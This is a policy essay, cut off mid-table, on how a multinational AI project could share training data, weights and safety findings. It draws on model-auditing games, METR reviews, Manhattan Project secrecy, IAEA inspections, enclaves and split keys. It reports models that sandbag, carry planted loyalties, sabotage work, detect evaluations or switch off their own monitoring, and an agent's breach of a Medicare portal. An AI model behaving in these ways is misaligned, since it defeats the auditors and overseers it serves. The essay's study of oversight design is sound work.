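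The internal measurements pointed to deception in one of the guilty models, but they also reacted to harmless quirks in the innocent ones, such as frequent double negatives, which the other side had added to mislead the auditors. In a second phase, the auditors could train the models further, and this exposed the sandbagger they had missed. Training on a single correct worked answer was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance. However, the same training sometimes improved innocent models too, and the auditors' final score was still only two out of five, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

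In a joint project, each false alarm would be an accusation against a government. If a partner wrongly accused the host three times, others might ignore its fourth accusation, or the host might use the false accusations as a reason to restrict the partner's access.

### An easier case

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) got a better result with queries alone in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's own work, for example by deleting data, but didn't train them to hide it. A human auditor, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, had to distinguish them from two versions that weren't trained to sabotage. With help from an automated program that had produced about 2,100 test conversations, he classified all five models correctly within two hours.

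The program's summaries and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The program had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but they were hard to pick out among thousands of others with milder faults. The human found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

The researchers trained the saboteur models to misbehave on Anthropic's own work, but the models also misbehaved in some unrelated coding tasks, which made them easier to catch. A loyalty that appeared only in a narrow setting would be harder to find. An inspector might need to know how officials in the partner governments use the model, which could give foreign staff an advantage over the host's testers.

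Treutlein and colleagues warn that a model might behave well during an audit if it recognised the test. This is a concern with current models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. In 96% of cases in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects a test won't necessarily change its behaviour, but its good answers are less reassuring. Training data doesn't have this problem, because its contents don't change when someone inspects them.

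### What METR saw in the internal report

In all these games, the organisers decided what the auditors could see and had no wish to protect the model, but a real developer has its own interests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. It supported this partly by claiming that there was little risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment", which would presumably include a planted loyalty. Anthropic withheld parts of the report from the public but gave the internal version to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

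In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

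The withheld examples changed the reviewers' view of one safeguard but not their overall verdict. Jurkovic and colleagues based the review only on the report and ran no tests of their own. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. It had a good reason to keep some details private, since a public list of gaps in its monitoring would help anyone who wanted to exploit them. Still, people who read only the public version could not have known that the missing examples were unfavorable.

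In November METR published a study, conducted with much greater access, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

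Like METR's readers, a partner government could end up with an inspector's conclusion but little of the evidence. It would then have to decide how far to trust the inspector, which would be easier if the inspector were one of its own nationals or someone it had helped to choose.

### What partners lose with each kind of file

If foreign staff can't see the training data, they lose the evidence that worked best in both experiments that provided it. They could still question the model, and they would know to ask about the host first, but they would be relying on the host having planted the loyalty clumsily. They would also find it harder to clear the host, because a strange answer could come from a planted loyalty or an accident of training, and the data can help show which.

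None of these experiments tested how much the training code helps. But without the code, foreign staff couldn't confirm which documents the model learned from or see how training rewarded its answers.

Losing access to the weights seems to matter less, at least with the tools available in these studies. White-box methods did worse than good questioning in AuditBench and raised false alarms in the sandbagging game. But foreign staff would also be unable to train a copy of the model further, which was the most effective method in that game. They would have few other ways to find a hidden loyalty if the host had used poisoned data that looks harmless. And without some way to examine the weights, they couldn't confirm that the project had released the same model they tested.

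The host therefore has its best reason for secrecy about the things its partners lose least by not seeing. The conflict over the training data is much sharper.

If the host withholds safety findings, its partners lose the early warnings that its testers have already produced. A summary is a poor substitute for the full files. In the saboteur audit, a partner that received only the automated summary would have approved two of the three saboteurs, even though the files contained the conversations that revealed them.

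## Whether safety findings can be divided by nationality

A host might reply that some warnings are too dangerous to pass on. For that reason, Army officers in the Manhattan Project withheld the physics of the bomb from staff at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium. As a result, the staff were preparing to store the uranium in ways that could have killed them.

### Uranium in water at Oak Ridge

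In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled how the danger came to light. Los Alamos had sent Oak Ridge instructions for measuring how much uranium-235 a sample contained, but the Oak Ridge staff kept getting the measurement wrong. Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, wanted to go and watch them. The Army objected that its policy was to keep all the information from Los Alamos in one place. Segrè insisted and eventually went.

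Inside the plant he saw workers wheeling a tank of green uranium nitrate solution. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once they had purified the uranium, and they said they would. "Won't it explode?" he asked. As Feynman tells it, the Army first complained that someone had upset everybody by letting information reach the plant.

The compartments had produced the hazard in four steps:

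1. The physicists at Los Alamos knew how uranium-235 behaves, but not how Oak Ridge stored it.
2. The staff at Oak Ridge knew how they stored it, but not why a large amount in one place was dangerous.
3. Army officers knew roughly how much a bomb needed (Feynman says 20 kilograms "or whatever it was"). They reasoned that the plant would never hold that much purified uranium, so it was safe.
4. But water slows down neutrons, the particles that split uranium atoms, and slow neutrons split them much more effectively. Feynman recalled that a deadly reaction in water needed less than a hundredth as much uranium.

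This could happen without anyone being careless, because a need-to-know rule works only if someone recognises the need. The plant's staff couldn't ask for a fact they had never heard of, and the physicists didn't know it was needed because they had never seen the tanks. Segrè noticed the problem by chance, on a trip for another purpose.

Oppenheimer then had two groups at Los Alamos calculate how much uranium the plant could safely keep together, in water and as dry powder. Feynman, who led the powder group, took the results to Oak Ridge and found that the danger was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but had missed another stack on the other side of the wall. The remedy was simply to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and to space out the boxes.

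The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without the physics behind them. Feynman answered that people couldn't follow the rules without understanding them. He added, using a line Oppenheimer had given him, that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told the physics. The colonel thought for five minutes and let him explain. The engineers then set up their own groups to do the calculations and began redesigning the plant.

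This is one participant's recollection, told to entertain, with himself as the hero. His claim that the plant would have blown up is a guess. The project's overall safety record was good. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Safety* (2014) reports 62 deaths and 3,879 disabling injuries between January 1943 and June 1945, a rate about 62% below that of private industry. But those figures count only accidents that happened, so they can't show how close Oak Ridge came to an explosion.

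The same thing could easily happen in a joint AI project. Suppose an American team finds that the model sometimes switches off its own monitoring when it can edit system settings, and a Dutch hospital network has given the model that permission. If the finding stays in an American compartment, the Dutch won't know to ask about it, and the American team will be unaware that the hospitals are at risk.

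### What each kind of finding gives away

Sharing the uranium warning carried little risk because it didn't explain how to build a bomb. Some AI findings are more like instructions for doing something dangerous, so it helps to sort findings by what a careless or hostile reader could do with them.

| Finding | What a member could do with it | How someone could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Look for the same fault in its own systems | Attack the weak point before anyone fixes it |
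| Method for testing or interpreting a model | Check the host's results | Get more ability out of another model |
| Result showing that a model can help make weapons | Vote on release and prepare defences | Copy the instructions, if the report includes them |
| Way past a model's safeguards | Block it | Use it immediately |
| Improvement that also raises capability | Make its own models safer | Build a stronger rival model |

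Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered what safety work even rivals such as the United States and China might do together. They assessed whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities generally, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software. They judged that cooperation would be easier on methods of verifying claims about AI systems and on shared safety protocols than on shared infrastructure and evaluations.

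Partners should be able to share at least as much as rivals can. They don't necessarily need to withhold everything rivals would, because they have already agreed to build a model together.

Incident reports are usually the easiest safety findings to share. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries agree on what counts as an incident, which ones to report, and who should receive which details. Australia had reason to want such an agreement in 2026. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government didn't learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a November article in Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

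For about three months, Australian officials couldn't investigate what the agent had done or check whether other portals had the same weakness. A private note naming the portal and the date would have let them start and would have been of little use to an attacker. The delay may have come from slow detection rather than a decision to keep quiet, and may have had nothing to do with nationality. But if a joint project sent every incident report through the host's security office before other members could see it, delays like this could become routine.

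Safety testing methods can be sensitive. Testers try to draw out a model's best performance to find out how dangerous it could be, and the techniques they use can also make a model more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved results on many tasks and later became part of the standing instructions for some reasoning models. A precise test of a dangerous ability can also guide someone trying to build a model with that ability.

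A method is also of limited use to a partner that can't apply it to the joint model. Some methods need white-box access, which could let the partner's researchers copy the weights. The researchers can often develop these methods on older models, whose theft would matter less, but they would still need access to the current model to check it.

Some safety methods are easy to separate from the secrets around them. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible partly because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Since the United States could share these designs with an adversary, a host should need a specific reason to withhold a safety method from an ally.

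In a report on weapons tests, the information members need for voting is often on different pages from the dangerous details. A member deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much the model helped people with little training, how the testers measured this, and whether the safeguards stopped that help. The member doesn't usually need the conversations in which the model explained what to do.

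This is also where nationality has its best claim. Suppose the joint model can solve a difficult problem in nuclear weapon design. Britain and the United States already have such weapons, while Germany and Japan have promised not to acquire them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty also forbids the nuclear powers to help them do so. Sending the full result to Tokyo could break that promise even if every Japanese official kept it secret. (The case for keeping citizens of hostile states out of weapons tests is different, because it depends on the risk of leaks.)

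The same reasoning wouldn't justify treating a British biologist differently from a Dutch one, since both countries have renounced biological weapons. The project could limit the details of most dangerous findings to people who need them for defence, whatever their nationality.

Sometimes a partner has more sensitive information to protect than the host. Bucknall and colleagues point out that working out how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure can require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. The Dutch government, for example, might want to know whether the joint model could shut down its power grid, but not want to reveal the grid's weaknesses to American testers. It could ask for the test method and run the test itself.

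A technique for bypassing a model's safeguards is dangerous for as long as it works. If the host runs the only copy of the model, it can block the technique first and tell its partners how it worked afterwards. But in one of Belfield's designs, licensed bodies in each member country hold their own copies. These bodies would need the details immediately to protect their copies. If they were only warned that a technique existed, they might have to switch the model off.

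The host has a better argument for restricting safety methods that also raise capability. Bucknall and colleagues mention reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its training, as a safety technique that also improves performance. A partner denied such a method loses a commercial or military advantage but isn't left exposed to urgent danger. But many safety methods make models at least slightly more useful, so a host could use this category as an excuse to withhold almost anything.

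### The cryptography warning of December 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, the American companies Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses affected nearly every country, but the companies told the US government first, reporting them promptly and consulting it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the affected algorithms, the methods used to find the weaknesses and the exact dates of the discoveries.

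The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The advice was therefore to switch to those standards sooner.

The US government had issued its own warning three days earlier. As Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026), three US agencies said the discoveries affected some cryptography in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects sensitive American networks and also breaks foreign codes, told the operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch.

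Britain learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026), Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. He wouldn't name the algorithms, and he said questions about who had made the discovery and why its details were secret were "for NSA".

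Whitehouse's confidence suggests that British experts had seen enough to judge the finding, though they may have been relying on the NSA's assessment. Britain is also one of America's closest intelligence partners, so its treatment is weak evidence of what a newer or smaller partner would get. Clark and Roussi reported in *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus* (2026) that European officials and researchers feared having to rely on American intelligence agencies to tell them whether their digital infrastructure was secure.

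The best argument for the secrecy is that nobody can repair these weaknesses quickly. They are in the underlying mathematics, so organisations have to replace the affected systems, which can take years. If the companies had published a working method, attackers could have started using it while most defenders were still planning the switch. Someone who had recorded encrypted messages might also have been able to read them. Giving every government the full details would have carried some of the same risk, because many have agencies that would like to read other countries' messages.

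The American agencies have that interest too, so partners might not trust them to decide alone. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and notes that only people with access to classified information can say. He also cites a Reuters report that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed conditions for any future work, including security clearances and a "first look" at findings.

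If the host's intelligence agency saw a joint project's safety findings first, it would have time to use a flaw against the host's partners before warning them. Keeping the partners out would also be harder than it was for Anthropic and OpenAI. If a Dutch mathematician were on the team that found the flaw, she would know about it as soon as her American colleagues did, and the host would have to order her not to tell her own government.

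### Sharing the warning but not the method

A member that doesn't receive a warning can't protect its own systems or vote sensibly on whether to release a model. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would need support from other members for major decisions such as deployment, but that safeguard does little if those members vote without knowing what the tests found. But sharing detailed findings with more recipients makes a leak more likely.

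One compromise is to tell every member government that a danger exists, how serious it is, which systems it affects and what to do about it, while restricting the method of triggering it to a small group. This would work well for many findings. The hospital network in the earlier example could withdraw the model's permission to edit settings without learning how the testers had provoked the behaviour.

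The cryptography warning came close to this compromise, and its results were mixed. The remedy was clear, and people could start switching to the new standards without knowing how the attack worked, but the severity of the threat was much less clear. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), seemingly mixed messages from government and industry left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge it. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply while shares in cybersecurity companies rose.

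The official statements don't strictly contradict each other. Military secrets may have to stay secret for decades, so a weakness can be urgent for a classified network even if it poses no immediate threat to bank accounts. But without the technical details, outsiders had trouble working out which warning applied to them. Soghoian fears that this uncertainty will lead to a rushed, expensive switch that takes important systems down. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and allow them to speak publicly.

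People who knew the method also seem to have moved faster. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. Britain's cyber agency kept its timetable, under which organisations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, though Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines weren't optional. This is only suggestive, because two technology companies can change their systems faster than a whole country can, and about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. Still, a partner that sees the host's own agencies hurrying should probably take that more seriously than the official severity rating.

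The warning also revealed part of what it was meant to hide. According to Soghoian, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, studied which algorithms the NSA wanted operators to remove and inferred that the discovery might be an attack, using ordinary computers, on a common type of encryption based on 256-bit elliptic curves. Whether or not he was right, a foreign service could make the same inference and use its own AI models to search for such an attack. A project therefore can't assume that it is harmless to reveal that a danger exists, especially when the recommended fix indicates where the flaw is.

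Oak Ridge is a harder test, because the colonel had proposed almost exactly this compromise, which was to tell the staff what to do but keep the physics at Los Alamos. It might have worked for a plant that never changed, but the engineers were about to design a new one, with pipes and valves that nobody at Los Alamos had seen. They needed to know why uranium became dangerous in water so that they could recognise the danger in places that Feynman's rules didn't cover.

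Feynman saw a similar effect in a group that ran calculating machines at Los Alamos. It had solved three problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers meant. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the work, it solved nine in three months. (Feynman had also taken over from a distracted supervisor, so the explanation probably doesn't deserve all the credit.)

The compromise therefore needs to explain how the danger arises in enough detail for members to recognise it in their own systems. At Oak Ridge this meant explaining how water affects neutrons, but not how to assemble a bomb. For an AI model that evades monitoring, it might mean describing the permissions and kinds of task that set off the behaviour, but leaving out the prompts that trigger it most reliably. For some jailbreaks and cryptographic attacks, any explanation detailed enough to help defenders may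 also help attackers. The project would then have to restrict the explanation and accept that some members will be less well protected.

Even a generous version of the compromise depends on an honest severity rating. If the finding is that the model favours the host, or that the host skipped a test, the host has a reason to call it minor. Its partners would receive a warning on time and in the agreed form, but could still vote to release a model they would have rejected if they had seen the evidence. Some of the people who read the full finding and set its rating therefore need to come from other member countries.

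## Arrangements that protect secrets and still allow checking

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries aren't turning nuclear material into weapons, has faced a similar problem. More than 100 countries without nuclear weapons have nationals among its inspectors, and none of its staff have formal security clearances. When the agency came across a bomb design, it had to rely on a few people to read it on everyone else's behalf.

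### Inspectors from selected countries

In December 2003 Libya revealed that it had a complete set of drawings for a nuclear device, which had come from Pakistan. Only two inspectors read them for the IAEA, one French and one American, both trained weapon engineers whose governments had cleared them. The American, Robert Kelley, says in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that they had one day with the drawings.

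They used that day to list what Libya would need to build the device, such as machine tools and high explosives, and then visited about 20 sites to look for those items. In public they said only that the drawings were consistent with an implosion weapon and that the agency couldn't judge whether it would work. Secrecy rules forbade them to confirm or deny that the design was accurate.

The IAEA had nowhere secure to keep the nuclear weapon drawings from Libya, so they went to American and British vaults, but the agency still owns them. IAEA (2004) told its members that sensitive items had left Libya under its supervision and remained under its seal. According to VOA's *Libya Hands Over Nuclear Weapons Design to UN* (2004), American experts were to open the drawings with UN officials present.

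In Iraq in the 1990s, American specialists did much of the weapons work, but Kelley describes no rule that reserved it for nuclear-weapon states. The most important inspectors of Iraq's centrifuges came from Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, which knew the technology. The inspectors did restrict Iraq's written declaration by nationality, giving the full version only to the five permanent members of the Security Council, all of which have nuclear weapons. One of the five then leaked some of the material when a US Army office published unredacted portions of a draft that included information on bomb design. The IAEA's Iraq office had to ask the United States to take the material off the internet.

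Kelley doesn't explain why the excluded countries accepted the Libyan result, but his account suggests some reasons. They had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, so they had no legitimate use for the drawings. A joint lie was less likely because the two readers answered to different governments, and France had opposed the American invasion of Iraq less than a year earlier. The secret part of the work was also small, because ordinary inspectors of any nationality could count the uranium.

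A government that reads the secret files may still reject the result. The United States received the inspectors' full reports on Iraq and invaded in 2003 despite their finding of no nuclear programme. An American survey after the invasion confirmed nearly everything the inspectors had said.

A joint AI project could use the Libyan method if it found that its model can help design nuclear weapons. British and American specialists would read the details, and Germany and Japan would receive the conclusion. The method is much less suitable for a finding that the model has a planted loyalty, because the victim would be a partner in the project, whereas the countries that couldn't see the Libyan drawings were bystanders. The Dutch government would want one of the two readers to be Dutch, or at least to come from another country that the model might betray.

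### A green light or a red light

An information barrier is a device or procedure that checks a secret object for an agreed property and reveals only whether the object has it, so nobody has to read the secret.

Britain and Norway began building an information barrier together in 2007. It was the first time a country with nuclear weapons and a country without them had collaborated on such research. In the version that Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe, a detector records the gamma rays coming from a sealed container, and a small computer compares them with what the declared material should emit. The computer shows a green light if they match and a red light if they don't, then deletes the measurements.

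An inspector who sees only a coloured light has to trust the box that shows it, so the two countries designed the box jointly from ordinary electronic parts. Before a measurement, the inspector can ask the host to swap any module for another, and can then take the removed module away to check it for tampering.

Britain and Norway tested it in June 2009 at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. Norway played a nuclear power dismantling a bomb and Britain sent the inspectors, so that no Norwegian could learn anything about real British warheads. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium. The hosts took away the inspectors' phones and watches, issued numbered notepads, and read the notes before letting them out. The inspectors put glitter on the hosts' seals and photographed the random pattern, so that the hosts couldn't replace a seal without changing the pattern.

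The light was green all four times, and the inspectors were highly confident that the object they had followed for several days was the same one throughout. But they couldn't confirm that it had been a bomb in the first place, because a host could put the right material in a dummy. The two governments call this the "initialisation problem" and left it unsolved. (There were humbler problems too. Some seals peeled off the painted walls.)

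In December 2010 the countries played their real roles, with Norwegian inspectors at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. This time the hosts had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help. They provided no building plans and wouldn't discuss how the containers were made. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the inspectors left with an incomplete picture of the site and doubted whether they could stop a host from faking a measurement.

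The box kept improving, and by 2012 it was measuring real plutonium in Scotland to check whether the proportion of one isotope exceeded an agreed threshold. In 2015 the two governments still called it a research tool. The *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* from IPNDV, a larger international partnership, is fairly optimistic that barriers could help many countries monitor the dismantling of warheads. But an earlier programme involving the United States, Russia and the IAEA tested barriers between 1996 and 2002, and Kelley writes that the participants declared success but never used the system, because they judged the risk of leaks to inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons too high.

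The 2010 exercise suggests that a barrier is of little use when the host won't explain what surrounds it. For example, a host could allow a test of the joint model but refuse to say how the model had reached the test machine. Its partners would then have a score without knowing whether it came from the joint model.

### A sealed test for a model

The AI equivalent of the box is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A test would work like this:

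1. The host sends the weights into the enclave in encrypted form, and the partner sends its test questions in the same way.
2. The chip signs a fingerprint of all the software running inside it. (A fingerprint here is a short number computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.) Both sides check that the software will run the test and do nothing else.
3. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, and only the score comes out.

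*Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) proposes a system of this kind for safety benchmarks, with the results in a public registry. Researchers have already built a prototype. Hiding the questions also benefits the partner because, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out, a developer who can't see a test can't train the model to behave well only on that test.

Software makes one part of the initialisation problem easier. Identical copies of the weights have the same fingerprint, so the enclave can publish the fingerprint of the model it tested, and the members can check that the project released that model, which no one can do with a warhead. But the fingerprint does not show whether the model is honest.

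The guarantee also depends on the chip. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) warns that it fails if the chip's secrets leak or the manufacturer mishandles the keys used to certify them. This is awkward for a project hosted by the United States, because the American government could try to obtain the keys for Nvidia's H100, an American chip that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies as the most relevant current example. The same review finds that the technology needs more research before governments could rely on it, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a well-resourced state.

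Even a perfect enclave can run only the checks that someone thought to request. This works for confirming that a model scores below an agreed level on a weapons test, but is much less useful for finding a loyalty in the model whose beneficiary and trigger are unknown. Auditors have mostly found such loyalties by reading the training data and following odd clues.

The partner could instead send an AI investigator into the enclave to read the training data and report a verdict. Scher and Thiergart think an AI system that both sides trust could be very useful for such checks if the technology develops favourably. A person would still have to read whatever the investigator flagged, because monitors have often raised false alarms.

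### Mixed compartments

If checking requires a person to read a secret file, the project can choose who reads it. It can limit access to a mixed compartment, a group whose members must come from several countries, so that some of the host's partners can read the file but most of the staff cannot.

The group could also require two people from different member countries to approve any change to the training data, any transfer of the weights and the closing of any safety report. The approvers' nationalities matter because the ordinary two-person rule, which the National Security Agency adopted after Snowden, stops a lone thief but wouldn't stop two Americans who had received the same order from Washington.

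Suppose a data group has five Americans, three Dutch, two Britons and two Japanese. An American wants to add 4,000 documents. The system holds the batch until someone of another nationality has opened, searched and signed it. The system then records a fingerprint of the approved dataset and sends that fingerprint to every member government. If the host later changes a document, the dataset will no longer match the fingerprint.

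In early 2003, according to Kelley, French investigators made two exact copies of each hard drive at Iraqi trading companies, computed a digital fingerprint, and left one copy with Iraqi officials under an IAEA seal. If the inspectors altered the evidence, the Iraqis could use their copy to prove it. A partner in a joint project could hold a sealed copy of the training data for the same purpose, if the host trusted the partner not to break the seal.

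The partner would still need to know that the host had trained the model on the approved data. Scher and Thiergart describe repeating part of a training run in a data centre that all sides trust. For example, the project could save the weights at 1,000 points during training. Inspectors would pick intervals between these points at random, repeat the training with the approved data, and check that they arrived at the same weights. If the host had used different data in three of the 1,000 intervals, inspectors would have about a 14% chance of catching it by repeating 50 intervals, and about a 66% chance by repeating 300. Repeating this much training gets expensive for a large model. Baker and colleagues also list detecting data designed to fool such checks as an open problem.

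Mixed compartments have few historical precedents. The French and American pair in Libya formed a very small one, and the British scientists at Los Alamos worked in mixed groups, but neither arrangement tested whether people could catch a partner cheating.

The second signature could become a formality. If the Dutch engineer receives 30 batches a day, she will probably start signing them after a glance, and the host could hide an important batch among the routine ones. Friendship with the hosts may also make her less careful. In the Norwegian exercise, relations between hosts and inspectors grew warmer over one week, which the two governments thought helped to build trust but needed managing.

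She also needs a way to contest a refusal. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a dissent channel that must resolve complaints, not just record them, with a representative who speaks for dissenters to keep them anonymous. Technical staff could also trigger an emergency pause. These recommendations were written for a purely American project, and anonymity would be hard to preserve in a group with only three Dutch members.

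One of her precedents, CRITIC, would suit a joint project well. This American system for urgent intelligence warnings sent each message to all its recipients at once. In its first year, it cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. If a joint project's test group could warn every member government in the same way, the host's agencies would no longer get warnings before the other members.

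### Splitting the key

Split custody protects the stored weights even from the people who guard them. In MacAskill's plan, published by Forethought, each of the nine founding members would hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. He adds the condition "if technically feasible".

The storage part is feasible. The project would encrypt the whole file with one key and divide the key using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. For example, suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The project picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line y = 7 + 3x, and gives the three people the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One person alone can draw a line through her point to any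 number on the axis, so she learns nothing about the key.

For six out of nine, the line becomes a curve with five random coefficients:

y = key + ax + bx² + cx³ + dx⁴ + ex⁵

Each founder receives one point on a curve that encodes the key. Any six points determine the curve and therefore the key, but five don't rule out any key. Real systems use arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after a large prime, so that the points don't reveal even the key's rough size. The project could lose three points and still decrypt the model, and any four founders could block decryption by withholding theirs.

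To decrypt the model, the United States would need five of the other eight founders, which is what MacAskill intends. But six of the others could also decrypt it without the United States, if they had the encrypted file in one of the data centres abroad. That conflicts with his voting rule, which lets the United States block any decision with its 52%, and Washington would surely object. The project could fix this by encrypting the file twice, once with a key that only the United States holds and once with a key that any five of the other eight can rebuild, so that neither side could open it alone.

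Decryption is the larger weakness. Chips need the decrypted weights to run a model, so the weights stay unencrypted in the machines' memory while it runs. Someone who controls those machines could copy the weights. The weights are also unencrypted during training, so the host could save a copy then and later encrypt the official one in front of everyone.

Chips with secure enclaves could decrypt the weights internally, but this brings back the doubts about whether the chips are safe from a state.

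Split custody is probably most useful together with MacAskill's kill switches. If the partners shut the model down during a dispute, the host couldn't restart it from the stored file without their shares. This works only if the host has no secret copy.

The split key does not prevent or detect a secret loyalty. If someone has trained the model to favour Washington, nine governments would guard it just as they would a model without that bias.

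### Reading without copying

The project could let staff work with the weights or the training data only on monitored machines, in rooms from which they can't send or carry anything out. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside one closely monitored data centre with strong security.

Another proposal is to cap the speed of the connection between a group of chips and the outside world. The connection would be fast enough for a model's written answers but too slow for the much larger exchanges that chips need when they train a model together. The cap would also slow down anyone trying to steal the model's weights. With invented figures, if the weights fill two terabytes and the connection carries one megabyte per second, copying them out would take 23 days even if nobody else used the line, which would give the monitors a good chance of noticing.

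The cap does little to protect training code. A page describing a valuable method takes a fraction of a second to send, and an engineer who has read it can remember it. Monitored machines therefore protect the weights best, large datasets fairly well, and ideas hardly at all.

The rules of the secure area affect how well an inspector can check. In the Norwegian exercise, the hosts read the inspectors' notes and supplied all the equipment in the secure area. A cheating host could therefore remove evidence or provide a search program that skips incriminating documents. The inspectors also had an office outside the secure area, where they compared photographs of the seals using their own software. The Dutch engineer would likewise need to run her own search tools on the training data, after the host had checked that the tools contained nothing that could transmit the data. Two people from different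 countries should review her notes.

An American group is drafting a security standard for such a site, aimed at security level five (SL5), the top of the RAND scale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with more than 50 participants, including people from AI laboratories, chip suppliers and data centres. Their standard covers computers, buildings, staff and supply chains, and they want American laboratories to be able to implement it within three to six months of deciding to.

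The task force says that current best practice falls short of SL5, and that laboratories will probably not reach that level before AI automates a significant amount of AI research. A project that started soon would have to begin with weaker protection than its rules were written for.

SL5 is also designed to keep foreign states out, but in a joint project the government guarding the building may be the one that cheats. The site could fully meet the standard and still send its alarms only to Washington. To monitor each other, the partners would need their own staff in the control room and their own copies of the logs. Security officers could fairly object that every extra person and every outgoing line gives an attacker another way in.

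### Assessors among the host's staff

Independent assessors could also work among the host's staff every day. They could then learn what ordinary work looks like and notice departures from it more easily than visiting inspectors could.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

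The assessors' independence would also depend on who could dismiss them. If the host had invited them, it could send them home if they became inconvenient. The members would do better to appoint them jointly and require a joint decision to remove them.

The project could recruit assessors from several countries and let a panel from three member countries, rather than the host, rule on each proposed redaction. One cleared official in each member government could read the full report. The host would give up some secrecy, but far less than if the report were published.

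### One project under four designs

A project hosted by the United States might have nine member countries and 1,000 staff, 600 of them American and 400 from the other eight countries. Three things might go wrong. A member might steal the weights, whether a partner through one of its engineers or the United States through its control of the building. An American team might plant training data that makes the model loyal to Washington. Or a test might show that the model can evade its monitors, and a manager might record this as a minor fault.

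The table's judgements for each case are inferences from evidence on weapons inspections, spies and model audits, because no one has run such a project under any of the designs.

| Design | Theft by a member | Planted loyalty | Hidden safety failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open among staff | Detect: administrators of any nationality. Stop: hardly anyone, because so many people can copy the file | Detect: any researcher who reads the data. Stop: partners, by voting against release | Detect: any researcher who reads the raw results. Stop: partners, by vote |
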